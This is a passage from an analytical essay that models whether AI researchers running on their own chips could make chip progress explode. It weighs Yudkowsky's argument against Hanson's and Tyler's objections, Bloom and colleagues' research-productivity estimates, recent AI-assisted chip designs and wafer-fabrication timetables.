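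He therefore thinks the scenario understates the pace of AI progress, but it probably overstates the pace of chip progress, because nearly every simplification in it removes a possible source of delay.

Physical limits are the least troublesome of these. Yudkowsky and Chalmers both accept that nobody can do infinite computation in finite time. But if researchers kept doubling their speed every 18 subjective months up to a limit of a million times human speed, they would reach it about 90 seconds before the 36 months were over. A limit matters more if progress slows on the way to it, as Yudkowsky thought it might. The initial doubling time matters too, because the stepwise total is always twice as long. Computing power per dollar for AI chips has recently doubled every 1.7 years, which would give a total of 3.4 years if researchers could turn all of the gain into speed. Transistor density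 at its recent pace would give more than twenty years.

Yudkowsky also assumed that robotic hands and sensors would improve as quickly as computers. For the case where they don't, he replaced the curve for computing speed with a curve for sensors and manipulators, R_sm, so that dy/dt = R_sm(y), where *y* is the time researchers spend using their hands and instruments. If hands doubled in speed only every six years of use, adding up the doublings step by step would give a total of twelve years, however quickly the researchers could think.

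In 2013 he acknowledged that sensors and manipulators had generally improved more slowly than computers. He pointed out that nobody had much reason to build faster ones while human brains were the slow part, and expected investment to move to whatever was holding research back. But he also granted that building new instruments takes longer than rewriting software. Even his slower variant assumes that better hands can speed up every physical step, but some steps, such as running a test until parts fail, don't depend on hands.

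The post also has everyone else running on the chips, including the customers and the investors who pay for factories. If only the engineers ran on chips, they would have to sell each generation to people living at ordinary speed.

### Can parallel chips make one mind faster?

A mind can think faster only if its chips finish each step of its thinking sooner. Since about 2004, processors have gained many transistors but little clock speed, so most of their extra computing power comes from doing more operations at once. A program whose steps must run in sequence gains almost nothing from running more operations at once.

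Yudkowsky's researchers were brain emulations, programs that reproduce the activity of particular human brains. An emulation has to calculate what billions of neurons do in each instant of simulated time. Because brains do a great deal in parallel, it can divide the neurons among many processors. With more processors it finishes each instant sooner, so the emulated person thinks faster. Yudkowsky stipulated that the emulations were not yet running on so many processors that adding more would stop helping.

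Once the work of simulating an engineer is divided as finely as it can be, adding processors no longer helps. The time needed to compute each simulated instant then depends on how fast the processors run and how quickly they exchange signals. More chips could still run more researchers, so the speed explosion would turn into the growth in numbers that Solomonoff described. That growth would be weaker by Yudkowsky's reasoning, since he held that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

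The extra hardware could also go into larger minds. In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff argued that a machine with *n* times the capacity would be much more than *n* times as productive, because its parts could share ideas in full detail while human scientists have to put theirs into words. The equation for faster researchers does not cover such a gain in ability.

### Hanson's objection

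Robin Hanson objected in the comments on the 2008 post that the model was "extremely stark" and left out "the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models". Nine years earlier, in a mailing-list discussion of Moravec's equations, he had explained what those items were. In a message headed *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hanson (1999) complained that such exercises were attempts to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth. Anyone can write equations that reach infinity and equations that don't, and here too he preferred the ones already tested on past growth.

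In the usual kind of model, growth depends on several factors, such as capital, technology, population and skill:

dY/dt = F₁ᵃ × F₂ᵇ × F₃ᶜ × …

*Y* is total output, and each exponent is below 1, so increasing one factor alone brings smaller and smaller gains. If the exponents add up to more than 1, increasing all the factors together brings growing gains. Hanson asked whether the factor changed by any new technology would be enough to move the whole economy from diminishing to increasing returns.

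He also found the word "recursion" unclear. If it meant accelerating growth, nobody had established that sped-up researchers would produce it, and if it meant a loop of factors that encourage one another, many such loops never accelerate. Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither. He meant a change to a system in which a quantity that had grown with time, y = F(t), now sets its own rate of growth, dy/dt = F(y). The resulting growth could be explosive, but it could also be slower than the original, or stall for a billion years if *F* went flat. This clarified his definition but did not add the missing factors to the model. In a later comment Hanson wrote that he did not know how Yudkowsky told a "tremendous" influence from a "fractional" one. He added that a very simple model might define the difference clearly, but he did not see how to extend that to more realistic models.

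Hanson's factors would weaken the feedback a good deal. If research output rose with the square root of the researchers' speed and nothing else changed, the gift of chips from six doublings ahead would make progress 8 times as fast instead of 64. In the continuous version, chip speed would still become infinite, but after 52 months instead of 26, provided each unit of research still multiplied chip speed by the same amount.

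A fixed wait limits the speedup more. If chip progress consisted entirely of learning cycles with twenty days of thinking and forty days of making and measuring wafers, researchers running on their own chips would shorten the doubling time from 18 months towards 12, but never below that.

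## Is Moore's law already driven by its own computers?

Yudkowsky treats the engineers behind Moore's law as minds of constant speed, but those engineers got better computers every few years. Tim Tyler, a blogger who often commented on Yudkowsky's posts, thought this refuted the argument. Chip engineers use computers to design the next computers, so the feedback that Yudkowsky expected from AI has existed for decades. The historical curve already includes its effect, and Tyler saw no reason to expect progress to rise above that curve as machines do more of the work.

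In *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Tyler granted that engineers' DNA may not have changed in a century. But he argued that their education had improved, citing the Flynn effect (the long rise in average IQ scores), and that they had gained microcomputers, software and the internet. He quoted Bo Dahlbom's remark that "you can't do much thinking with your bare brain". Tyler expected the machines' share of the work to grow gradually, and thought it crude to divide the process into a human period followed by a machine period.

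His objection may also explain the shape of the curve. If engineers add transistors at a rate proportional to the power of their computers, growth is exponential even though the engineers never get faster.

### Computers from the past and the future

Yudkowsky proposed two tests of this idea in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. In the first, Intel's engineers in 2008 have to work with computers from 1998. In the second, they get computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so they can use the machines but not learn how they work. If computers drove Moore's law, engineers with the old machines would add only as many transistors per year as they did in 1998. With the new machines, they would progress about ten times as fast, with a doubling every 1.8 months.

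Chip technology improves about a hundredfold in ten years if it doubles every 18 months. At 1998's absolute rate of improvement, the next doubling after 2008 would therefore take more than two centuries instead of 18 months.

Yudkowsky guessed that a doubling would take only slightly longer with the old machines, something like 19 months instead of 17 with the new ones. He had never worked at Intel, and he based the guess on his belief that the company spent little on computing compared with salaries and factories.

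His guess implies a very weak feedback loop. If a hundredfold gain in computing power shortens the doubling time from 18 months to 17, progress speeds up by about 6%, which is roughly what happens if the pace is proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.012. With that exponent, chip speed in the equation for continuous upgrades still becomes infinite, but after about 180 years instead of 26 months. Over the first fifty years, the doubling time would fall only from 18 months to 13. Any rise in the difficulty of improving chips could easily hide that change, and Burg and Ausubel found that the doubling time grew longer.

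Returns can be this small even where computing power clearly helps. Chess programs' ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially, according to a post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. The post suggests that designing machines may be similar. If the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of a machine's intelligence, intelligence grows barely faster than a straight line.

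The tests distinguish between engineers who use faster computers and engineers whose minds run on them. An engineer with a 2018 computer gets simulation results sooner but still needs the usual time to understand them and think of the next design. Engineers who were themselves software would gain far more, because the 2018 chips would speed up their thinking too. Yudkowsky put the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart in the first group. Engelbart's inventions made him a somewhat more productive engineer, but not enough to bring the next inventions much sooner.

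Tyler replied that Yudkowsky had done "the wrong sum". Intel's chips also help the people who write its design software, build its monitors and publish what its engineers read. A fair test would limit everyone, not just one company, to 1998 computers. The complaint is reasonable, and the effect would surely be larger than a month. But most of these people also think at human speed, so the wider test would still measure the value of better tools.

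### Could Intel have managed with old machines?

Other readers disputed the guess itself. One, writing as GenericThinker, said that nobody could design a modern chip on 1998 hardware, because engineers have to simulate a chip before making it, and the simulation takes more computing power than the chip provides. Intel already had a research chip as fast as the best machines of 1998, which did roughly one trillion calculations per second. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would connect many old computers together, which would cost more but still only an insignificant fraction of its income. He acknowledged that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder.

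Chip design uses a great deal of computing. Engineers describe a circuit in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves on each tick of the chip's clock. Software translates the code into logic gates, places the gates on the chip and routes the wires between them. Simulation programs predict how signals will travel, and verification programs search for cases where the circuit gives a wrong answer. Engineers can't test every case. As one commenter noted, a chip with 128 bits of input has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. A machine that tested a billion of them per second would need about 10²² years to finish.

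Engineers also use software to design the masks. The finest details on a chip are about as small as the wavelength of the light that prints them, or smaller, so the light blurs them. To compensate, the software calculates distorted mask patterns that will print as the intended shapes. Nvidia said in 2024 that a typical set of masks could take 30 million hours or more of processor time. If processors were a hundred times slower, the same job would take about 340,000 of them a full year.

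A commenter named Jed, who had spent two years in process engineering at Intel, thought the relationship between computing power and progress was probably "close to linear". The slowest signal path limits a chip's speed, and engineers need physically realistic simulations to find it. Better simulations also let them leave smaller safety margins. Intel generally couldn't replace fast processors with clusters of slow ones, because software that divides a simulation among many processors is hard to write and even harder to change, and few people can do it. Yudkowsky admitted he "had no idea they depended so heavily on actual physics simulations".

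He then asked Jed for numbers. Jed estimated that computers from ten years ahead would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. Intel wouldn't want hundreds of times as many similar chips, so he guessed it would use the faster cycles to try much more radical designs. He was less sure about the effect on developing the manufacturing process, which sets the size of transistors and so limits how many fit on a chip. Much of that work consists of physical experiments that faster computers wouldn't speed up, so he conservatively assumed no effect.

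The two estimates therefore conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky badly underestimated how much computers matter to circuit design, but on Jed's assumption, sealed boxes from 2018 would barely change how fast transistor density grows. That assumption is probably a little too strict, since computers also help with process work. One of Jed's colleagues at Intel wrote software that used an electron microscope to watch a working chip, and found the source of manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to diagnose.

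Yudkowsky's guess for the old computers looks weaker than his guess for the new ones. Computers are a necessary input, so Intel might have lost far more than a month per doubling if it had only had 1998 machines. With 2018 machines, other parts of the work would soon have limited its progress.

Jed also observed that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Engineers used each generation of computers to simulate the next, which was harder to simulate. This is good evidence for the loop Tyler described, and a real case of capability keeping pace with difficulty, which Yudkowsky had thought unlikely.

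### AI as a chip designer

All the tools in this argument left the thinking to people. Since 2020, AI systems have taken over some of it.

Google began with chip layout. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system, later called AlphaChip, that learned to place a chip's components by trial and error, with a score for each finished layout. In under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts, while the best alternatives took experts several weeks for each of the dozens of blocks in a modern chip.

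Other researchers disputed the quality of these layouts. Google's side replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had not run the method as published, notably by skipping pre-training, in which the system trains on other chips. The critics then tested Google's released pre-trained version. In the latest text of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they report that simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes and keeps mostly the good ones, did better with far less computing. They knew of no outside group that had published a successful reproduction of Google's results by November 2025.

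Even on Google's figures, the effect on the whole schedule would be modest. According to the 2020 work, designing a chip takes years, and engineers can lay out many blocks at once. Saving four weeks from a two-year project would shorten it by about 4%. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that generates and tests variations of computer code, improved a chip's circuitry rather than its design schedule. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips.

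By 2026, AI could design a whole accelerator, a chip specialised for AI calculations. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) describes a prototype from Architect Labs. In under two weeks, an AI system wrote its RTL, verification material and the software to run it. The design already runs AI models, but on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture. Nobody had to make a wafer, so the project shows how short the design stage can become, but not how soon a factory could deliver the chip.

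OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, was manufactured. It is built for inference, the running of AI models that are already trained. OpenAI (2026) announced the chip with its partner Broadcom in June, and said it had taken nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the manufacturer. It believed this was the fastest such cycle ever for an advanced chip of this type. OpenAI's models sped up parts of the design and optimisation. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), they shortened the rounds of design, measurement and verification, and improved the arithmetic circuits so that more computing power fitted on the chip.

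The nine months cover only the middle of the project. They started from the initial RTL, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Peddie dates the blank-sheet start to mid-2024 and tape-out to about 16 months later, in November 2025. OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026, about a year after tape-out. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Builds Its Own AI Chip in Latest Challenge to Nvidia*, Broadcom's chief executive expects meaningful scale in 2027 and full production only in early 2028.

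These dates allow a rough estimate of what AI contributed. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI halved the typical development time. If the usual time from RTL to tape-out is therefore 18 months, and AI accounts for all nine months saved, then going from blank sheet to first deployment took about 30 months instead of 39, which is 1.3 times as fast. Going from blank sheet to full production was about 1.2 times as fast.

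AI probably doesn't deserve all the credit. OpenAI also attributed the speed to Broadcom's expertise and to designing hardware and software together. The research firm SemiAnalysis took the schedule as proof that AI is accelerating chip design, but also mentioned heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team.

AMD's experience is better evidence about design work at an established chipmaker. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the work condensed a year of development into under five months. The 14% gain in PPA, a combined measure of power, performance and area, is considerable beside the roughly 20% increase in density that a new manufacturing generation now brings, although the two figures measure different things. The chip had not yet come out, so these are gains in design time and quality, not yet in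 delivery.

Most chip designers are only starting to get such tools. The design-software company Synopsys planned to make its Autopilot platform, which has seven specialised AI agents, generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*).

In manufacturing, the clearest gain is in calculating masks. Nvidia's cuLitho software does this work on graphics processors, and Nvidia said at its launch in 2023 that a mask that had taken two weeks could be ready overnight. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's processors, has since begun using the software in production. This is the most direct form of Tyler's loop, since chips are helping to make the masks for later chips. AI can also help engineers interpret defects and decide what to change in the next learning cycle, but they still have to wait for the next batch of wafers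 to go through the factory.

### How strong is the loop now?

The answer depends on the version of Moore's law. For transistor density, the feedback from better computers to denser chips is still weak. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* notes that TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometre process, which human engineers had developed years earlier. Designing the chip faster gave OpenAI earlier access to those transistors but did not make them smaller.

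The loop is stronger for the computing power that users get from a given number of transistors, and Jalapeño comes close to closing it. On one openly available model, it can deliver 1,459 tokens (pieces of text) per second to a single user, compared with 535 on the Nvidia system OpenAI tested. An AI designer running on the new chip could write its code about 2.7 times as fast. AI-written code for selected parts of the same model also ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on the chip as code by human experts. But Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that the chip isn't designed for training, so OpenAI still depends heavily on other companies' hardware to make its models smarter.

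One fast project is also a one-time gain, like Yudkowsky's single bond. OpenAI's second-generation chip is well into development, and the gap between it and the first will be more informative than the nine months.

Human engineers still limit how much design can speed up. Suppose AI took over 60% of the thinking in a project and did it instantly. The thinking would go only 2.5 times as fast, because people would do the other 40% at their usual speed. Faster chips couldn't raise that limit, so any further gain would have to come from AI taking over more of the work.

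Tyler was right that the loop exists, and his gradual transition describes the present better than a sudden switch from human to machine engineers. But his objection needs a loop strong enough to have shaped the historical trend, and the evidence points to a weak one for transistors. This only partly supports Yudkowsky. If computing power did not set the pace, either the engineers' thinking or the wait for wafers may have. In circuit design, where thinking clearly matters, design cycles stayed about the same length for decades while only the tools improved, and began to shrink once AI did some of the thinking. The record of engineers working with better tools is therefore a poor guide to what faster engineers would do.

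## Did a constant amount of research produce Moore's law?

Yudkowsky's series, in which chip speed becomes infinite after 36 months, starts from the premise that researchers of constant speed doubled computing speed every 18 months. The engineers' brains did run at a constant speed, but the industry hired many more engineers over the years and spent far more on their work. If a growing workforce kept the trend steady, progress would have slowed with a fixed group of engineers. The later doublings in the series would then take more than 18 subjective months each, and whether chip speed still becomes infinite in a finite time depends on how much longer they take.

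### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth

Bloom and colleagues collected the research budgets of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip equipment from around the world. They measured research effort by dividing each year's total by the average income of American men with a university degree, which gives the number of skilled workers the money could have hired. This also roughly adjusts for talent, since a less able researcher usually earns less and so adds less to the total.

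They measured the output of this research by the classic version of Moore's law, in which transistors per chip double every two years. That equals continuous growth of about 35% a year, and they assumed this rate held from 1971 to 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity, meaning growth per unit of effort, fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. It fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

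The 18-fold rise depends on which research budgets are counted. The most conservative version includes only a fraction of each firm's budget, equal to the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, and gives an 8-fold rise. A broader count gives 26-fold. Effort rises 347-fold for Intel alone and 352-fold for Intel and AMD together, but these two figures are a poor guide to the industry. Intel had only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so almost any later budget is very large by comparison.

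The blogger behind Nintil doubted that chip designers such as Broadcom belonged in the total, so he recalculated research effort using only TSMC and the equipment makers. It still rose about 8-fold from 1995 to 2015. He found no plausible selection of firms that made research productivity constant. Some of the extra research served other goals, such as saving power, but that can't explain much of the decline in productivity. For that to explain the decline, the share of research aimed at packing in transistors would have had to fall from 100% to about 5%.

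### How fast did the work get harder?

Bloom and colleagues describe the rising difficulty with an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = α A⁻ᵝ S

*A* is the level of the technology (here transistors per chip), *S* is research effort, and α is a constant. The diminishing-returns exponent β sets how quickly improvement gets harder as the technology advances. If β is zero, improvement never gets harder, and a fixed workforce can sustain exponential growth forever. Yudkowsky's series assumes this. If β is 0.2, research productivity halves each time *A* grows 32-fold.

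Growth stays steady only if research effort rises just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which means effort must grow at β times the rate of the technology. Chip research effort grew about 7% a year and transistor counts grew 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2.

That is very low compared with 3.4 for the productivity of the whole US economy and 2.5 to 7.2 for most crop yield estimates. The only lower figure in the table is for one measure of cotton research, where productivity rose. For each percentage point of progress, chip research got harder more slowly than almost anything else Bloom and colleagues studied. Its productivity still fell 18-fold because the industry increased its effort so quickly. They suggest that demand for better chips grew fast enough to make even the less productive research worth paying for.

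The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, questioned whether "harder" was the right word. He was responding to an early draft that estimated a 25-fold rise in effort. By his count, chips had become 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so 25 times as many researchers were adding 32 million times as many transistors with each doubling. He saw no reason to treat exponential growth as the normal case just because exponential models are easy to write down.

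*Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an article in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, illustrates the objection with a cook who invents one recipe a year. The cook's collection grows by 10% a year when it has ten recipes and by 1% when it has a hundred, although the cook is as inventive as ever. But the article defends the exponential baseline, because researchers' tools improve along with everything else. In the standard growth models, better tools should let the same number of researchers maintain the same percentage growth, but in practice they have not.

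DeLong's objection can be stated in terms of β, which would be 1 if a unit of effort always added the same number of transistors, as the cook adds recipes, and 0 if it always added the same percentage. The measured value of 0.2 is much closer to the exponential case, which DeLong thought was an odd default.

The 0.2 figure also includes the effect of better tools. Engineers had ever better computers, as Tim Tyler pointed out, and the equation does not count those improvements as effort. The problems themselves must have become harder faster than 0.2 implies, with better tools offsetting part of the added difficulty. This net figure is the useful one for a forecast, provided that the tools keep improving as they did.

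### Three cases

Suppose chips start out improving at 35% a year, β is 0.2, and chip speed rises in proportion to *A*. Both *A* and *S* start at 1.

If effort stays fixed, the equation becomes dA/dt = 0.35 A^0.8, which gives A = (1 + 0.07t)⁵, with *t* in years. After ten years chips are 1.7⁵, or about 14, times as good, compared with 33 times under steady growth. Over the 43 years from 1971 to 2014, fixed effort would have improved chips about 1,000-fold instead of 3.4 million-fold, and the next doubling would have taken another eight and a half years. Moore's law did not come from a constant amount of research, and on this estimate a constant amount could not have produced it.

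The second case is Yudkowsky's, in which the researchers run on the chips, so effort rises in proportion to chip speed. Setting S = A gives dA/dt = 0.35 A^1.8, whose solution is A = (1 − 0.28t)^(−1.25). A becomes infinite after 1/0.28, or about 3.6, years. Without diminishing returns it would do so after 2.9 years, so diminishing returns delay the explosion by about nine months but don't prevent it.

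In the third case β is larger. If it is 2, each doubling of chip speed doubles the researchers' effort but makes the next step four times as hard. Chips then improve linearly and are only 4.5 times as good after ten years. At the dividing line, β = 1, faster researchers and harder problems cancel exactly and growth continues at 35% a year. This is the outcome Kurzweil suggested to Yudkowsky in 2001. It would require a high enough β, but no miraculous coincidence.

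| Research effort | β | Improvement after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 14-fold |
| Growing 7% a year, as it did historically | 0.2 | 33-fold |
| In step with chip speed | 0.2 | infinite after 3.6 years |
| In step with chip speed | 1 | 33-fold |
| In step with chip speed | 2 | 4.5-fold |

The equation also covers a single, permanent tenfold increase in engineers' speed. If effort is all thinking, progress starts at ten times its old rate, then slows as the problems get harder, returning to 35% a year after about 13 years. By then chips would be 100,000 times as good, an improvement that would take 33 years at the ordinary pace, though physical limits might well end the process sooner.

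### Does the steady record rule out a steep difficulty curve?

Yudkowsky thought the regularity of Moore's law was evidence about how quickly chips get harder to improve. If they got harder to improve so quickly that even researchers running on them could not cause an explosion, then human engineers, who never got faster, should have managed only subexponential progress, meaning growth whose percentage rate keeps falling. They managed exponential progress, so such a difficulty curve would "falsely retrodict" slower progress than actually occurred.

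The inference fails if research effort grew. A β of 1.2 is high enough to prevent the explosion, yet it fits steady growth of 35% a year if effort grew by 42% a year. Any positive β fits, given the right growth in effort. The inference also fails in the other direction. With a β of 0.2, a fixed workforce would make subexponential progress, but an explosion would still be possible. We can't tell from the shape of the curve whether β is low enough for an explosion without figures for research budgets, which Yudkowsky did not use.

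If research effort consists of thinking that speeds up with the chips, the budgets support Yudkowsky's conclusion, although his argument for it fails. For β to reach 1, effort would have had to grow as fast as the chips, about 3.4 million-fold between 1971 and 2014, but it grew 18-fold. Even the 352-fold figure for Intel and AMD implies a β of only 0.39, and the second case would then reach infinity after 4.7 years.

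### How firm is the estimate?

The 35% is an assumption, and the true rate was probably lower for much of the period. *Measuring Moore's Law* finds that prices of memory chips, contract-made chips and Intel processors began to fall more slowly. Burg and Ausubel's later doubling time for density, 33 months, corresponds to about 25% a year. Using that rate raises β to 0.27, which changes little.

A separate estimate for graphics processors is close to the original. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Davidson's (2023) finding that returns to hardware research were about 5.2 between 2006 and 2022, meaning that computing power per dollar grew about 5.2 times as fast as the research put into it. That makes β about 0.19. Davidson's range of 4.3 to 7.1 gives a β between 0.14 and 0.23.

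Recent figures for transistor density are much less favourable. TechInsights' *The R&D Crisis redux* reports that the research cost of developing a new chip generation up to its first product design has been growing by close to 30% per generation. Each generation now adds only about 20% to density. These figures imply a β of about 1.4, or just under 1 if wages rise by 3% a year and a generation lasts three years. The calculation is crude because the two figures come from sources that may not cover the same years. But it puts density close to the threshold at which the explosion disappears, while computing power per dollar remains well below it. Computing power per dollar is the more relevant measure for researchers who run on chips, although part of its recent growth comes from specialising chips for AI, which designers can't repeat indefinitely.

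In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object to the whole method because an economist who chooses a separate β for each industry and period can always match the data. The 0.2 therefore summarizes what happened and has not passed a test that it could have failed. Research productivity might have fallen for reasons unrelated to the level of the technology, such as changes in policy. Bloom and colleagues themselves mention the possibility that established firms moved towards defensive research to protect their markets.

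Fort and colleagues found that US firms' patents per research dollar rose from 1977 to 2021. Similarly, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that the returns to US manufacturing firms' research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. They also found that the results of this research became obsolete faster as competition between rival technologies grew.

Neither result is specific to chips, and the complaint that economic growth is a poor measure of ideas matters less here because a transistor count measures the technology directly. The finding about rivalry may matter more. If competing chipmakers increasingly spent money solving the same problems separately, effort would have grown without making the industry's best chips improve any faster. The estimated β would then be too high, and the true β would be even more favourable to Yudkowsky.

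### Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, draws the opposite lesson from the 18-fold figure. He argues against the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy ones are caught first and the rest are shrewder and live deeper. He also cites drug research, where the number of approved drugs per billion dollars fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. On his account, Moore's law lasted as long as it did only because the industry kept adding labour and capital at an unsustainable rate.

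Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same decline, because fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents". He grants that they would master a large body of existing knowledge more easily than people do. But he argues that even a small rate of diminishing returns has a very large effect when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad is right that a new kind of researcher doesn't make the remaining problems easier, but researchers running on the improved chips would also think faster. With a β of 0.2, a thousandfold improvement in chips makes further progress four times as hard. The researchers would think a thousand times as fast, so progress would be 250 times as fast as at the start. After a millionfold improvement, further progress would be 16 times as hard and the researchers a million times as fast, so progress would be 63,000 times as fast. Diminishing returns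 would slow progress overall only if β were above 1, and Thorstad offers no estimate of β.

He leaves room for this answer in a footnote to his article, where he explains that diminishing research productivity concerns what a fixed amount of research yields, not how much research AI systems could supply. The argument for an explosion depends on the amount of research growing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the same 18-fold figure and argues that automation could raise research output by far more than rising difficulty reduces it, though it leaves open whether a slowdown has already begun in AI research.

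Thorstad's case works better against minds that become smarter than against minds that become faster. He finds that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. If each doubling of computing power added only a fixed amount to a machine's research ability, the research needed would eventually outgrow that ability, even with a β of 0.2. But a researcher who runs twice as fast does twice as much thinking in a calendar year, however hard it is to turn computing power into intelligence. Thorstad's stronger objection to faster minds is that factories, materials and energy could hold up the whole process, even if β is low.

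### More researchers or faster ones?

The 18-fold rise came from a growing industry, while Yudkowsky's scenario has researchers who think faster. The two differ because members of a large group waste some of their effort repeating one another's work and explaining their results to colleagues. Some steps must also follow one another, which causes a delay that Yudkowsky had raised against Hanson. He illustrates it with the programmers' saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month.

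Economists represent the waste by replacing *S* in the equation with *S* to the power λ. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results, reasoning that wages already allow for falling talent and that a workforce that grows gradually should duplicate less work than one that doubles in a year. As a check, they tried three-quarters. Research productivity in chips then falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, and β drops to about 0.15, because crowding now accounts for some of the apparent rise in difficulty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports the same adjustment for the whole economy, where β falls from 3.1 to 2.4.

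Faster researchers would avoid much of this crowding. Suppose λ is three-quarters for extra researchers, but extra speed counts in full. The explosion then arrives after about 3.3 years if better chips are used to run the researchers faster, and after 4.7 years if they are used to run more researchers at the same speed.

The value of λ is uncertain, however. Because effort grew steadily, the chip record determines only the ratio of β to λ. GATE starts from a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.077, which fit the history of graphics processors exactly as well as 1 and 0.19 but give very different forecasts for a sudden change in effort. With GATE's figures, ten times as much effort would at first make progress only 2.5 times as fast. If effort rose in step with chip speed, an explosion would take almost nine years, starting from the same progress of 35% a year.

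Speeding up engineers also has a disadvantage compared with hiring more of them. A company that hires a thousand engineers gets more people to do hands-on work and usually buys equipment for them, while a company that speeds up its existing engineers gets no extra people or equipment. Faster engineers are better for a long chain of reasoning, but a larger staff is better for running a thousand separate tests.

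### What did the money buy?

So far these calculations have treated research effort as thinking, but Bloom and colleagues measured spending. A chip research budget pays for salaries, but also for equipment and materials such as test wafers and the machines that process them. The 18-fold rise therefore does not mean that 18 times as many people were thinking about chips. A firm that kept the same staff and bought much more expensive tools would also have raised the figure.

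Spending is a reasonable measure of research for asking whether chips got harder to improve, but a poor one for predicting what faster engineers would do, because they would speed up their own work and not the supply of wafers and tools that spending also covers. Estimates for AI software have the same weakness. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that research on AI software and computing power grew together, so an estimate may credit the research with gains that came from the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests tracking each input separately and weighting its growth by its share of spending. That would help for chips too, but chipmakers would have to publish how much of their research spending goes to people and how much to wafers and tools.

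Without that breakdown, we can still use the equation to work out how much thinking has to matter for an explosion. Suppose research effort rises only with the square root of chip speed, because wafers and tools don't speed up with the engineers. With a β of 0.2, the explosion then takes about 9.5 years instead of 3.6. If effort rises with chip speed to the power 0.2 or less, the explosion never happens. Yudkowsky's guess about Intel's engineers working with better computers implied a power of 0.012, so better tools alone would fall far short of causing one.

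## How much of a new chip generation is thinking, and how much is waiting?

Research budgets combine spending on engineers, wafers and tools, so we can't tell from them how much of the work on a new chip generation is thinking. The timetable is more informative. Faster thinking would shorten the time spent deciding what to test and interpreting the results in each learning cycle, but not the weeks that test wafers spend in the factory.

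### A test wafer's route through the factory

Shang-Yi Chiang, who joined TSMC in 1997 as its head of research and development, describes how a cycle starts in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022). Engineers simulate an idea, then test it on a group of wafers. They process some of the wafers differently from the rest so they can compare several settings in one run.

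Factories build chips in layers. For a typical layer, one machine adds a thin film, another coats it with a light-sensitive material, and a lithography machine prints a pattern on it through a mask. Other machines then etch away the uncovered parts, or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The wafer goes through this sequence dozens of times, for a total of many hundreds of steps. Because each layer sits on the one below, the factory can't save time by making them all at once.

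Chipmakers measure the pace of wafer processing in days per layer. McLellan (2016), in *Moore's Law Slowing?*, reported that TSMC aimed for one day per layer and had already reached 0.6 on its 28-, 20- and 16-nanometre processes. At those rates, a process with 80 layers would take 80 or 48 days. Industry estimates for newer processes are longer. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2021 estimate of about 12 weeks for an average wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, or 1.2 to 1.75 days per layer if an advanced process has 80 layers.

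Machines work on the wafer for only part of that time. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) divides a batch's time in the factory into processing, waiting and transport. The waiting is mostly queueing for busy machines, so a factory can speed up development wafers by letting them jump the queue. This delays everyone else's wafers, and the development wafers still need the full processing time. For an urgent batch on a leading-edge process, a plausible guess is 0.6 days per layer, which would be about seven weeks for 80 layers.

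Engineers then test the wafers' transistors electrically, cut some chips open to look at them under electron microscopes, and stress others with heat and high voltage to see how soon they fail. To save time, they also run "short loops", which include only the steps they want to study.

### How many learning cycles fit into one generation?

Chiang recalls that around 2000 a generation took about six full learning cycles, plus short loops. TSMC's rivals needed two years for a generation, or about four months per cycle, while TSMC needed a year to a year and a half, or two to three months per cycle.

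TSMC's 5-nanometre schedule is a rough guide to a more recent generation, with about three years, or 156 weeks, between the pilot line and risk production. The table assumes that measuring the wafers and deciding what to change takes four weeks in each cycle, and that cycles don't overlap.

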